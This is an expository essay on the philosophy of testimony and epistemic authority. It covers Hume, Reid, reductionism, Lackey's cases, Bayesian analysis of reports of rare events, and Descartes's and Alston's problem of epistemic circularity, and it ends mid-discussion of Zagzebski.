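# Epistemic authority, deference and the ethics of believing on others' word

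## Believing on another's word

People learn most of what they know from others. Their own date of birth is an example, since nobody remembers being born. Someone who wants to check the date can ask a parent, who may misremember, or look at the birth certificate, which a clerk filled in from what a parent or a hospital reported. Teeth and bones can narrow an adult's age only to a span of years, and whoever examines them relies on tables of human growth that other people compiled.

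More witnesses help less than one might hope, because checking one speaker means relying on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of relying on Bill to check Alice, on Carly to check Bill, and then on Alice again or a fourth person to check Carly. Scientists are in the same position. Lipton (1998), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, pointed out that a scientist takes most of her theories and almost all of her data from others, and trusts the labels on the chemicals even in her own experiments.

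Yet hardly anyone doubts their birthday, and doing so would be odd. Philosophers working in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge, try to explain why such trust is reasonable and how far it should extend. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Social Epistemology*, the field's fundamental question is arguably whether, and under what conditions, to take people's word.

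Some AI researchers now ask the public to believe, on their word, that AI could end humanity. This is a much harder request, because there is no earlier case to look up, few listeners could judge the technical arguments, and other researchers think the danger is far smaller.

### Testimony, credence and defeat

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything that someone says or writes and offers as true, from a stranger's directions to a scientific report, not just what witnesses say in court. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* applies the term whenever one person tells something to another.

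A person can accept testimony more or less firmly. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone might have a credence of 0.999 in their date of birth and 0.6 in rain tomorrow. Jäger (2022) observes in *Epistemic Authority* that, strictly speaking, any difference in credence is a disagreement. A doctor with a credence of 0.9 that a rash is harmless disagrees with a patient whose credence is 0.6, even though both think it is probably harmless.

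A belief is justified when the person who holds it has good enough grounds for it, though it can still be false. Suppose a friend who is a reliable sports reporter says that the home team won last night. Believing her is clearly justified. Believing a complete stranger who says the same thing is much less clearly justified, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even though the listener has no reason to doubt him.

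A belief can also lose its justification through a defeater, a reason that removes the support for it. Philosophers distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater supports the opposite belief strongly enough to outweigh the original grounds. An undercutting defeater shows that the original evidence does not count, but it need not favour the opposite belief. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, illustrates undercutting with Fred, who believes some widgets are red because they look red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that red light is shining on them. Fred's belief is no longer justified, since white widgets would look the same to him, but for all he knows the widgets are still red. *Justification and Defeat* uses nearly the same case and describes the defeater as undermining the connection between looking red and being red. If the colleague had instead told Fred that the factory's records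 listed this batch as white, she would have given him a rebutting defeater.

A belief about a date of birth can be rebutted or undercut. A hospital register that gives a different day rebuts the certificate. Learning that the town's clerk always wrote down the day of registration as the day of birth undercuts it, and the certificate then gives very little support for the date, though the date may still be right. Fred's defeater was itself testimony, and he was right to take a colleague's word over his own eyes.

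Deference means adopting another's view because it is theirs, without judging the question on its merits. Someone who accepts a theorem without reading the proof defers to the mathematician who wrote it, while someone who accepts it after working through the proof line by line does not. Deference also differs from obedience, a contrast that Jäger takes from the philosopher Benjamin McMyler. A soldier can carry out an order that he thinks stupid, but nobody can believe an authority without trusting that authority for the truth.

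### Experts and authorities

An expert is far more reliable about a subject than most people, because they have better evidence and more skill in using it. An epistemic authority ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief) for a given person is someone they have reason to regard as much better placed than themselves to get a question right. In everyday speech the two terms are nearly interchangeable, but a person can be either one without being the other.

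Croce's *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities* gives the standard illustration. A child correctly believes that fish breathe, but he imagines that they come up for air once a day, at night, when nobody can notice and catch them. His grandmother, who has no particular competence in zoology, gives him a more sensible explanation, and he accepts it. She need not know much about gills, as long as her explanation fits better with what else people know about animals. She is therefore an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, even though she is not an expert.

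Croce also imagines an expert who is nobody's authority, Professor Ivory Tower, who is eminent in quantum mechanics but has no students and shares her results with no one. Croce concludes that authority needs an ongoing relationship, because without one the authority cannot respond to what the other person needs. This requirement seems too strict, since it would deny authority to the author of a medical handbook, whose readers never meet him but have every reason to think he is better placed than they are to judge the right dose of a drug. Ivory Tower may lack authority simply because no one has heard what she thinks.

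Authority also varies with the company, in a way that expertise does not. In another of Croce's examples, the football manager José Mourinho is an expert on tactics wherever he goes. He is an authority for amateur coaches, but perhaps not for Carlo Ancelotti, who has won the Champions League more often. (Usage is not uniform here. Grundmann calls someone an expert only relative to a less reliable person, which brings his "expert" close to other writers' "authority".)

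Expertise in a field also does not guarantee authority on every question within it. According to *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025), a person's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded her belief about that question is, in ways that her expertise does not. A cardiologist who gives an opinion on a new drug before reading the trials is no less an expert, but she may not be an authority on that drug.

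### Four questions about authority

Jäger sorts the debate into four questions: what makes someone an authority, how others can identify one, how much weight they should give an authority's views, and what an authority can pass on to them.

Some philosophers hold that A is an authority for B if B thinks A is much better placed to know. A quack is then an authority for every patient who takes him for a great doctor, and two people who overrate each other are each other's authorities. Other philosophers could look only at the facts, which would make a good doctor an authority even for a patient who thinks she is a fraud. Jäger prefers to require both that B believes A is much better placed and that this belief is true. He adds that A should be able and willing to help B with what B wants to find out. The gap between them also has to be wide enough, so someone who is right 80 percent of the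 time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time.

Requiring truth creates a problem, because a patient may believe a skilled impostor with diplomas after making every check a sensible person would make. On Jäger's definition the impostor is not an authority, yet it is hard to say what the patient did wrong. A definition that requires good reason instead of truth counts the impostor as an authority for this patient and treats the patient's bad luck as a separate matter, though it doesn't make the impostor any safer to believe.

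That case already raises the problem of identification, since the people who most need an authority are the least able to test a candidate on the subject itself. Linda Zagzebski, whose 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* set much of the agenda for the current debate, holds that I should take someone as an authority when I judge, conscientiously, that believing her is more likely to get me the truth than working it out myself. That judgment usually has to rest on evidence about the person, such as her training or past record. This is somewhat awkward, because the layperson weighs evidence to pick out an authority and then believes the authority on her say-so. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* treats this as a problem in its own right. Mistakes in identification can have bad results. Jäger suggests that people who spread conspiracy theories and people who habitually believe fake news both mistake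 charlatans, and sometimes themselves, for trustworthy informants.

Suppose a person has found a real authority and knows it. How much should the authority's opinion count against the person's own reasons? On the preemption view, it should replace those reasons, while on the total evidence view, it should be added to them as one strong reason among others. The cases below mostly concern this question. Philosophers disagree about it most sharply, and it remains even when authorities are easy to identify.

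Jäger's last question is what an authority can pass on to someone else. Belief passes easily, and knowledge seems to pass too, as when a parent tells a child the date of her birthday. Understanding, which Jäger describes as a grasp of the systematic connections within a complex whole, is harder to pass on. Several philosophers, including Zagzebski, hold that testimony can at best prepare someone to understand. Croce partly disagrees. Following the philosopher Kenneth Boyd, he divides understanding into the information and the grasp of how it fits together. Testimony supplies the information, but the listener has to do the grasping. In easy cases, making sense of the words is all the grasping required, so the grandmother can give her grandson an understanding of how fish breathe just by explaining it, but nobody comes to understand the equations of fluid flow that way.

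Croce has a second story about the same pair, in which the grandmother only asks the boy questions. He has seen a huge yacht in the harbour and decided that boats float because fish hold them up. She asks how many fish are under the yacht. He thinks there are hundreds, so she asks why no fishermen are trying to catch them. He is now unsure, and she asks whether fish hold him up when he lies in the water. He answers that the water does, and gives up his theory about the boats. He owes this improvement to his grandmother as much as the one about the fish in the first story, but here he did not defer to her, because she offered no view for him to adopt. An authority can therefore be useful to someone who never takes her word for anything, and a theory that covers only the transfer of true beliefs leaves this out.

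### Three standards for trust

Few people dispute that we can take our mother's word for our date of birth, perhaps because every plausible standard for judging trust supports doing so. She is the most accurate source that most people have. Her children don't miss a chance to think for themselves by believing her, since there is nothing to figure out, and demanding proof from her would be a strange way to treat her. In other cases, accuracy, the believer's own intellectual life and the believer's duties to others can support different conclusions, and some disputes about deference are really about which of these standards to apply.

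By the standard of accuracy, trust is good when it brings a person's beliefs and credences closer to the truth. This standard includes two aims, believing what is true and avoiding what is false, which can conflict. Someone who believed nobody would adopt none of other people's errors, but he would not know when he was born. Accuracy is easier to judge over many cases than in one. Trusting the weather forecast can be a good habit by this standard even though the forecast is sometimes wrong.

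Concern for a believer's intellectual life includes concern for their understanding, curiosity and ability to think a question through, as well as for how many true beliefs they hold. In Croce's example, a beginner thinks that the recipe for tuna tartare, a raw fish dish, calls for half an hour in the oven. A chef tells him not to cook the tuna. If he simply takes her word, he replaces a false belief with a true one but still doesn't know how to make the dish, which is what he wanted to learn. Jäger makes a similar point about teachers, who at least in many situations want pupils to see where their own reasons went wrong, or why they were right, rather than drop them and copy the teacher's view. Not every question deserves such effort; for example, a patient with a broken wrist may want it set without wanting to learn about the bone.

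Listeners have moral obligations when they decide whether to believe someone, and some of these are owed to the speaker. Jäger describes a family of theories on which a person who tells somebody something not only supplies evidence but also invites the listener to trust her, or gives an assurance that she will answer for. Refusing to believe her then means turning down an offer, and it can wrong her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a growing literature on the injustice of denying speakers the credibility they deserve. Lipton discusses a historical version of the idea in the historian Steven Shapin's account of the Royal Society, the scientific academy of seventeenth-century England. Its members decided what to believe largely by deciding whom to trust, and they mostly trusted gentlemen. Under the gentlemen's code of honour, doubting a gentleman's word had consequences too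 serious to risk.

Shapin argues that testimony is by nature a moral matter because accepting it means trusting someone. Lipton is not persuaded. He replies that scientists also decide whether to trust their instruments and data, and no one wrongs a thermometer by doubting it. His reply shows that trust alone does not make testimony a moral matter, but it is compatible with the view that people, unlike thermometers, sometimes have a claim to a hearing. The believer may also owe something to the people affected by the belief. A parent who dismisses a warning about a child's allergy takes a risk on the child's behalf, which is a reason to investigate further before disbelieving the warning, though it does not make the warning more likely to be true.

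Grundmann makes the conflict between these standards explicit in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*. He attributes part of the present distrust of experts to two ideals inherited from the Enlightenment: that people should use their own critical thinking without restriction, and that every rational person's judgment deserves some weight as evidence. He argues that these ideals lead people away from the truth, and he has since returned to the limits of critical thinking in a book, *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026). Because his objection is about accuracy, someone who values thinking for oneself as part of a good life could accept everything he says about error and still keep the ideal, but would then have to say how many mistakes they would accept to keep it.

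## Whether to believe a stranger's directions

The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a man, Morris, who has just arrived at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult who passes how to get to the Sears Tower. The passer-by, who knows the city extremely well, correctly tells him that it is two blocks east, and he believes her at once. Lackey uses the case to show that a person can know something without deserving much credit for getting it right, since most of the credit here seems to belong to the passer-by. Hardly anyone thinks Morris is foolish to believe her, but it is surprisingly hard to say what makes his belief reasonable, given that he had never met her before.

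Reductionists hold that Morris needs positive reasons to think the passer-by reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. They are called reductionists because, on their view, his trust reduces to things he has perceived, remembered and inferred. Anti-reductionists hold that he needs no such reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts their view, he has a presumptive right to believe what people tell him, and he loses it only if he has a defeater that nothing else removes. Seeing the passer-by puzzle over her own tourist map might be such a defeater.

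### Hume and Reid

The best-known early reductionist is the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In "Of Miracles", a chapter of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argued that people trust witnesses only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. If people did not generally have fair memories, some inclination to tell the truth, and a sense of shame when caught lying, there would be no reason to believe anything they said. Since trust comes from experience, it should vary with experience. Hume becomes suspicious when witnesses contradict one another, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they claim, or speak hesitantly or too forcefully. Morris's passer-by gives little cause for suspicion by these standards, since she has nothing to gain from sending him the wrong way and answered without fuss.

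Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to trust what others say, before experience gives them any reason to. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes the central passage from Reid's *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), which describes two complementary principles. The principle of veracity is a propensity to speak the truth, so strong that even the greatest liars tell a hundred truths for every lie. The principle of credulity is a disposition to believe what others say, and it is unlimited in children until they meet with deceit. Reid considered children his best evidence. If trust came from experience, it would be weakest in the very young and grow as they learned, but it starts out strong and experience restrains it.

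This is a good argument about where trust comes from, but Hume could accept it and still ask what makes trust reasonable. People might be born with a tendency to believe and only later acquire grounds for it. Reid described his own life in much this way. He believed his parents and tutors by instinct, then found that they had been honest with him, and went on believing them for that reason. An inborn tendency could also be a bad one. Reid's view therefore also depends on the principle of veracity, since credulity would serve people badly in a world of liars. He thought that God had matched credulity with veracity. Readers who don't share his theology need some other reason to expect the match.

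Diller proposes a modest correction to Reid. People respond to testimony as if they were following the rule "accept others' assertions", but the rule has exceptions, which each person learns separately. This explains why two people can react differently to the same statement. A Chicagoan who had often seen visitors misdirected might hesitate where Morris does not.

### How much testimony anyone has checked

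Hume wrote of "our" observation that reports match the facts. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady, whose book *Testimony* (1992) did much to revive the subject, asked whose observation this was. If Hume meant the experience of mankind, each person learns of nearly all of it through other people's reports, so the argument is circular, as it was with Alice, Bill and Carly. If he meant each person's own experience, there is far too little of it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection, Morris would have had to check many reports about history, medicine, biology and other subjects himself to confirm that testimony is generally reliable, and he has neither the time nor the equipment. The reports he has checked are also a skewed sample, mostly about everyday matters such as whether the shop was open. Their accuracy is weak evidence that reports about the causes of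 the First World War are reliable.

Coady also had a more ambitious argument. He imagined a community of Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts, and argued that a visitor could never learn their language, because nothing would connect their words with things. The visitor could not even tell which of their noises were reports. If he is right, testimony can exist only where reports match the facts to some extent, and nobody has to establish that match by counting true reports. Even if the argument works, it gives Morris less than he needs, because the people of a city could use "east" correctly often enough for children to learn the word and still mislead half of the tourists.

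Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher, drew a different conclusion from the difficulty of checking testimony as a whole, which was that nobody needs to do it. Testimony is too mixed for its general reliability to matter much. Most people's friends are very accurate about what music they like and a good deal less accurate about politics. What Morris needs is reason to trust this speaker on this subject now. Philosophers call this local reductionism, in contrast to the global kind that Coady attacked. Fricker's hearer monitors the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and can do so more or less automatically, as a driver watches the road. (W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician, likewise asked for grounds to think a speaker both honest and in a position to know.)

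Lackey and several others have used cases like Morris's against this view. Morris knows next to nothing about the passer-by, and very little about whether people in this neighbourhood answer such questions honestly, so his reasons seem too weak to support a confident belief. In a reply reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Kenyon points out that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still use information about the situation.

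Kenyon's reply seems right for directions, which are an unusually easy kind of testimony to check. Anyone who follows directions finds out within a few minutes whether they were any good. By the time he reaches Chicago, an adult like Morris has probably done this dozens of times, with strangers, in unfamiliar places. He may also have noticed that people who don't know the way usually say so. None of this evidence obviously rests on anyone's word. Coady's objection is much stronger against someone who believes a stranger's account of a medieval battle, which they can't check by going to look. Local reductionism may therefore be correct about Morris and still leave much of what people believe without support.

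Small children are a harder case for reductionism. A three-year-old seems entitled to believe her father when he says that the stove is hot, but she has not lived long enough to assemble a record of his accuracy. Fricker's answer was that people in the developmental phase may simply believe what they hear, and need positive reasons only once they have grown up. This deals with the child, but her reasons for trusting people as an adult will depend on a picture of the world, including what towns, maps and liars are, that she accepted in childhood without any reasons. A strict reductionist wants reasons that do not depend on testimony at any point, and it is doubtful that any adult has them.

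### A right to believe, and an alien's diary

The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave the anti-reductionist position its most careful defence in his 1993 paper *Content Preservation*. He held that a person is entitled to accept anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons against it. He argued that an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, because random processes seldom produce sentences. A rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth, since getting things right is part of what reason is for. The hearer may therefore presume that the message is true. For Burge, an entitlement is a kind of support that people can have without being able to state it, so a child can have one, and it does not depend on past experience of speakers. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anti-reductionists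 typically argue this way, from reasons that hold independently of experience.

The weak step is the one from rationality to truth, because a rational speaker with something to sell may have excellent reasons to lie. Burge was aware of this and held that lying, unlike truthfulness, needs a special explanation. Reid had similarly written that even the worst people never lie without some temptation. Both claims are plausible about passers-by, who have little to gain from lying to a tourist, but they are less reassuring about advertisers, who have a motive to mislead.

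Lackey argued against the presumption with a more unusual example. While out walking, a man sees an alien drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and to record that hungry tigers have eaten some of the writer's friends. The man has no evidence that this is false, but he also has no idea whether these aliens are generally truthful or whether the notebook is a diary, a novel or a school exercise. Lackey thinks it would be irrational for him to believe it, and concludes that lacking reasons for doubt is not enough. Perrine (2014), in *In defense of non-reductionism in the epistemology of testimony*, argues that the counterexample fails. An anti-reductionist could say that the man does have a reason for doubt, because he has just learned that the author comes from another planet and the marks may not mean what they would mean in English. But if mere ignorance about a speaker counts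 as a defeater, Morris has one too, and hardly anyone has the presumptive right.

Lackey's own view sets conditions for both the hearer and the speaker. She proposed it in *It Takes Two to Tango* (2006) to go beyond the two established options, and developed it in *Learning from Words* (2008). The hearer needs some positive reasons that do not rest on testimony, but they only have to be good enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker must also actually be reliable. Morris easily meets the hearer's condition because he knows what people are like and what giving directions involves, but the man with the alien's notebook does not meet it. Even a small child might meet it, if she has already noticed that supper usually appears when her mother says it will.

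Morris's justification therefore depends partly on whom he happened to stop. Suppose the first person past had been a bluffer who had never heard of the Sears Tower and guessed "two blocks east". Morris would have had the same evidence and formed the same true belief, but on Lackey's view the belief would not have been justified. Many people think of knowledge this way, since a lucky guess does not pass it on. The view is less natural for justification, because Morris, like the patient who trusted the impostor with diplomas, could not have done anything differently.

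### What the passer-by promises

On all of these views, the passer-by's words are evidence, or work like evidence, about where the tower is. The Harvard philosopher Richard Moran thinks these views leave out the assurance she gave by *telling* Morris the way. On this assurance view, his reason to believe her comes at least partly from her guarantee. Its defenders argue that a guarantee is not evidence, because evidence supports a conclusion whatever anybody intends, while a guarantee can only be given intentionally. A fingerprint in an ice cream shop, for example, shows that someone was there even if he would have preferred to leave no trace.

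Lackey objects that the assurance seems to make no difference to how well supported the belief is. Suppose a second tourist, Evelyn, is standing behind Morris and overhears the answer. The passer-by hasn't noticed her and promises her nothing. If Evelyn and Morris are equally good judges of what they hear and know the same things about Chicago, it is hard to see why he should be more confident than she is about where the tower stands. Another objection is that three-year-olds learn from their parents all the time, yet they usually can't do what the most detailed definition of telling requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that definition requires the hearer to recognise what the speaker intends them to recognise. Children usually cannot follow other people's thoughts about thoughts until they are five or six, and some autistic people learn to do so much later or never.

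Still, if the passer-by had carelessly sent them both into the river, Morris could complain that she had let him down, while Evelyn could only regret having listened. The assurance view explains this difference well, but the difference concerns what speakers owe their hearers. Moran also wanted the view to explain why the hearer's belief is justified, and Evelyn's case suggests that it can't do that alone.

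### Whether people filter what they hear

Fricker asks hearers to monitor speakers, and Hume assumes that they weigh them up, so it matters whether people can do this. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Dan Sperber and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for it, some directed at the source of a message and others at its content. Vigilance, as the paper describes it, is compatible with trust. People on a crowded pavement trust one another not to collide, and they can do so safely because everyone is paying some attention and would notice somebody lurching towards them.

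Experiments with children support part of this picture. Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004) let three- and four-year-olds watch two speakers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly. The speakers then gave different names to an object the children had never seen. Children who had worked out which speaker made the mistakes preferred the other speaker's name for the new object. This counts against the claim that small children have no reasons of their own to trust anybody, since they evidently acquire some quickly.

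In a study by Jaswal and colleagues (2010), an adult repeatedly told three-year-olds that a sticker was in one place when it was in another, and the children kept looking where she said. When the adult instead put an arrow on the wrong place without speaking, other three-year-olds soon learned to look elsewhere. The children seem to have found it especially hard to doubt a person who told them something, which is close to what Reid would have predicted.

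Adults are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. Bond and DePaulo (2006) found average accuracy of 54 percent across about two hundred studies, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Kourken Michaelian and Joseph Shieber have used such findings against reductionism, arguing that if justified belief requires hearers to be good at noticing false testimony, people have much less of it than they suppose. But laboratory studies remove much of what hearers normally rely on. When Park and colleagues (2002) asked people how they had discovered lies in their own lives, very few cited the liar's behaviour at the time. Most had learned from other people or physical evidence, often much later. Fricker's monitoring looks more effective if it includes noticing whether the answer fits the street signs than if it means only studying the passer-by's face.

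Michaelian also offered a different explanation, that testimony is mostly reliable because speakers are mostly honest, whatever hearers do. Sperber replied in 2013 that speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant and liars suffer for it later. This fits the Chicago case badly, though it is attractive as a general account, because Morris will never see the passer-by again and could not damage her reputation if he tried. Something else must keep her honest, perhaps habit or decency. Hugo Mercier, a co-author of the 2010 paper, went further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and argued that people are generally too slow to accept good information rather than too quick to accept bad. That may be true of political persuasion, his main subject, where most campaigns change few minds. It does not show that people can tell a reliable stranger from an unreliable one when, like Morris, they have no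 prior opinion.

### A rare event and a winning ticket

In his chapter on miracles, Hume gave a further reason for doubting reports of them. He argued that the more unusual an event is, the less a given report of it should persuade anyone. He quoted a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." Cato was famous for his honesty. Hume's maxim was that testimony establishes a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

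Probability theory makes it possible to test this. Suppose a witness is right 99 times in 100, whether or not the event has happened, and reports an event whose prior probability (its probability before anyone reports it) is 1 in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of the event E once there is a report R of it:

P(E | R) = P(R | E) × P(E) / [P(R | E) × P(E) + P(R | not E) × P(not E)]

In a million such cases, the event happens 100 times, and the witness correctly reports it 99 times. In the other 999,900 cases it doesn't happen, but the witness says it did in 1 percent of them, or 9,999 cases. Only 99 of the 10,098 reports are true, so the chance that a reported event happened is about 1 percent. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the event is, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with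 having in effect identified this fallacy. In Millican's example, a test for a condition that affects one person in a million is 99.9 percent accurate, but only 1 in 1,002 positive results is correct.

Now suppose that a newspaper, also right 99 times in 100, reports that ticket 4,127 has won a lottery with 10,000 tickets. This report deserves more belief than the witness's, even though the prior probability that ticket 4,127 would win was also 1 in 10,000. In a million draws, ticket 4,127 wins 100 times, and the newspaper correctly reports 99 of those wins. Other tickets win 999,900 times, and the newspaper misreports 9,999 of those draws. But its mistakes are spread over the 9,999 numbers that did not win, so on average only one of them names ticket 4,127.

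| In a million cases | Witness to the rare event | Newspaper naming ticket 4,127 |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 99 | 99 |
| False reports | 9,999 | 1 |
| Chance that a report is true | about 1% | 99% |

Hume's maxim gives the wrong answer about the newspaper. The newspaper has a 1 percent chance of error and the ticket had a 0.01 percent chance of winning, so a false report would be less remarkable than a win. By the maxim, the holder of ticket 4,127 should therefore refuse to believe that he has won. Millican traces the fault to Hume's comparing the event with any false report, when he should have compared it with a false report of this particular event.

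Richard Price, a Welsh minister who had prepared Bayes's work for publication, raised the lottery objection in 1767, in a reply that Earman reprints in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price observed that people believe reports of lottery results without hesitation, though the odds against any particular result are enormous. He concluded that improbability by itself never weakens testimony. Price said that if a witness is wrong one time in ten, whatever he reports is nine times as likely to be true as false, even if he reports that someone drew the only black ball from a heap with 99 white ones.

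Price was mistaken about the ball. In a thousand draws, the black ball comes out ten times, and the witness correctly reports nine of them. A white ball comes out 990 times, and he mistakes it for black 99 times. His reports of a black ball are therefore true 9 times in 108, or about 8 percent of the time, not the 90 percent Price claimed. Earman works out a similar case with 1,000 balls and gets 1 chance in 112. The lottery case is different because someone who misreads a number could report any of thousands of wrong ones, whereas someone who mistakes the colour of a white ball can only say "black". Price also made an easier claim, about a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events have turned out true two times in three. The next such report then has a two-thirds chance of being true, but this follows directly from his description of the newspaper, and he admitted that it was so obvious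 as to be trifling.

Price saw more clearly than Hume that a motive can change how believable a report is. If some friends have bet on a lottery number and a man who knows about the bet tells them it has come up, they will doubt him, but they would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. The arithmetic supports them. If the newspaper's clerk owns ticket 4,127 and prints that number whenever he prints a false one, all 9,999 errors fall on it and the report is again only about 1 percent likely to be true. Hume wrote that in country towns, two young people of equal rank cannot meet twice without the neighbours saying they will marry. This is a good example of errors falling on the same claim, though he used it for another purpose.

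Millican therefore revises the maxim to say that testimony makes an improbable event more likely than not only if a false report of that very event would be even less probable. This version is sounder than Hume's and much less sweeping, because applying it requires finding out how often people make up or imagine events of that sort. The same question arises when an expert says something that sounds absurd. Earman shows that for any witness who might err or lie, some miracle story would be too improbable to believe on his word. But it doesn't follow that some story with a prior probability above zero would be too improbable to believe no matter who told it. Hume also praised an Indian prince for refusing to believe the first reports of frost, and given his evidence, the prince did reason well. But if enough independent and disinterested travellers had told him about frost, he ought eventually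 to have changed his mind.

Morris can use this at the next crossroads. Suppose the tower is equally likely to be down any of four streets, and a stranger gets such questions right 80 percent of the time. If Morris asks "Which way is it?" and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other streets, an answer of "east" is 80 percent likely to be true. If he asks "Is it east?", a yes is only 57 percent likely to be true, because the stranger's mistakes about the other three streets all produce a yes too. If a second stranger independently gives the same answer, the figures rise to 98 and 84 percent. If the second stranger could hear the first, they may hardly rise at all.

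## Descartes's attempt to rely on himself alone

Morris could have walked around Chicago until he saw the tower, without asking anyone. René Descartes, the seventeenth-century French philosopher, proposed to treat nearly all his opinions that way. The Jesuits had given him one of the best educations in Europe, and he came away thinking that philosophers disputed everything they taught. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), he resolved to discard the opinions he had accepted so far and then admit only those that passed his own scrutiny. He compared this to pulling down a house with bad foundations. He also described old towns, where many builders had put up handsome houses along crooked streets, and concluded that it is hard to make anything really fine out of other people's pieces (Broadview Press translation, 2020).

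Descartes presented the plan as a personal one. In *Discourse on the Method*, he writes that he is describing the path he took, not teaching a method that everyone ought to follow. He also kept some of other people's opinions to live by, though he did not count them as knowledge. He compared himself to a man who needs somewhere to stay while his house is rebuilt. In the meantime, he would obey the laws of his country, keep the religion of his childhood and follow the moderate views of sensible people.

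In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes set aside every belief that he could find any reason to doubt. His senses had sometimes deceived him, he might be dreaming, and a powerful demon might be misleading him about everything else. He could not doubt that he existed, because he had to exist in order to doubt. He thought he was sure of this because he perceived it clearly and distinctly. To show that he could trust such perceptions in general, he argued that a perfect God exists and would not deceive him. But he accepted the steps of that argument because they seemed clear and distinct.

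The theologian Antoine Arnauld wrote to Descartes about this circle before the book came out. Descartes answered that he needed God's guarantee only for proofs he remembered going through, not for what he was clearly perceiving at the moment. This narrows the circle, but it leaves him trusting his present perceptions without proof that they are reliable.

### Checking a goldfinch

The American philosopher William Alston gave this difficulty its usual name, epistemic circularity. In his paper of that title, Alston (1986) imagines someone who believes, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A second person can check by looking too, but then she relies on her own eyesight. If they use a camera, somebody still has to look at the photograph. Even an ecology advanced enough to predict the location of every goldfinch would rest on earlier observations. Anyone who argues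 that the senses are reliable because they have a good record has to use the senses to compile that record.

The argument from the record is epistemically circular, which means that anyone who accepts its premises is already relying on the source whose reliability it is supposed to establish. It is not logically circular, because its conclusion is not among its premises, each of which reports only that someone believed there was a goldfinch and that there was one. Alston thinks that memory, introspection and reasoning are probably in the same position as the senses. He leaves open whether an argument from pure reason, like Descartes's, could show that the senses are reliable. Even if one could, we would still have to use reason to show that reason is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* cites Thomas Reid's remark that this would be like finding out whether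 a man is honest by asking him.

Alston's conclusion was more optimistic than Reid's. Perhaps a person can be justified in believing that a goldfinch is there simply because she seems to see one and has no reason for doubt, without first showing that her eyes are reliable. If so, she can justifiably infer from many such beliefs that her eyes are reliable. This inference could not persuade anyone who really doubted the senses, since he would doubt each of those beliefs too.

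This may be too generous. Alston himself later admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could say that if the ball is reliable, its record proves it. Jonathan Vogel gives a clearer example. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows and has never checked the tank any other way. Each time the needle points to "full", she notes both the reading and that the tank is full, and after many perfect matches she concludes that the gauge is accurate. Most people think she has learned nothing about the gauge, even if it is in fact accurate.

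Descartes therefore had to trust his own faculties without proof that they were reliable, as everyone does, so he could not cite such a proof as a reason to prefer them to other people's word. Some philosophers have argued that anyone who trusts their own faculties in this way must trust other people as well.

### Foley's argument from self-trust

In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), the American philosopher Richard Foley argues that trust in one's faculties and trust in one's opinions tend to go together, so both need examining. He thinks the most anyone can do is reflect carefully on their opinions and methods and keep those that stand up to their own criticism. He admits that a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, could pass this test and still be wrong about almost everything.

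Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, sets out the three attitudes to other people that Foley compares. An egotist never takes anyone's word. An egoist takes it only with evidence that the person is reliable on the subject. A universalist gives everyone's opinion some initial credit, even a complete stranger's, unless there is a reason not to. Foley defends universalism, in steps that run roughly as follows:

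1. I trust my own faculties and most of my opinions, although I cannot prove without circularity that they are reliable.
2. I took many of these opinions from parents, siblings and teachers without much thought, and formed later ones against that background.
3. My faculties are broadly similar to those of other people, including people in distant times and places.
4. If other people were generally unreliable, I would therefore probably be unreliable too.
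5. So I risk inconsistency if I trust myself and refuse to trust others.

The second and third steps are facts about the world that a person learns by using the faculties she already trusts. A creature that had grown up alone, with a mind unlike any other, could accept the first step and reject the conclusion.

Descartes still depended on other people, though he might have replied that he had given up everything his teachers told him. He wrote the *Meditations* in Latin, which he had learned from others, and his proof of God used ideas of substance and perfection from the philosophers he had studied at school. If those people had been thoroughly confused, he would have had reason to worry about the language and ideas in his proof.

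### Zagzebski's stronger version

Linda Zagzebski also starts from self-trust but reaches a stronger conclusion. As Anne Baril explains in a review of *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks that trusting one's faculties involves believing that they lead to the truth, feeling confident that they do, and acting accordingly. She holds that people naturally try to remove conflicts among their mental states. For example, someone who seems to remember turning off the sprinklers, but then hears them running, gives up the memory at once. Discovering epistemic circularity creates a larger conflict, between relying on one's faculties and having no independent proof that they are reliable. Zagzebski thinks the most rational way to resolve it is to keep trusting them.

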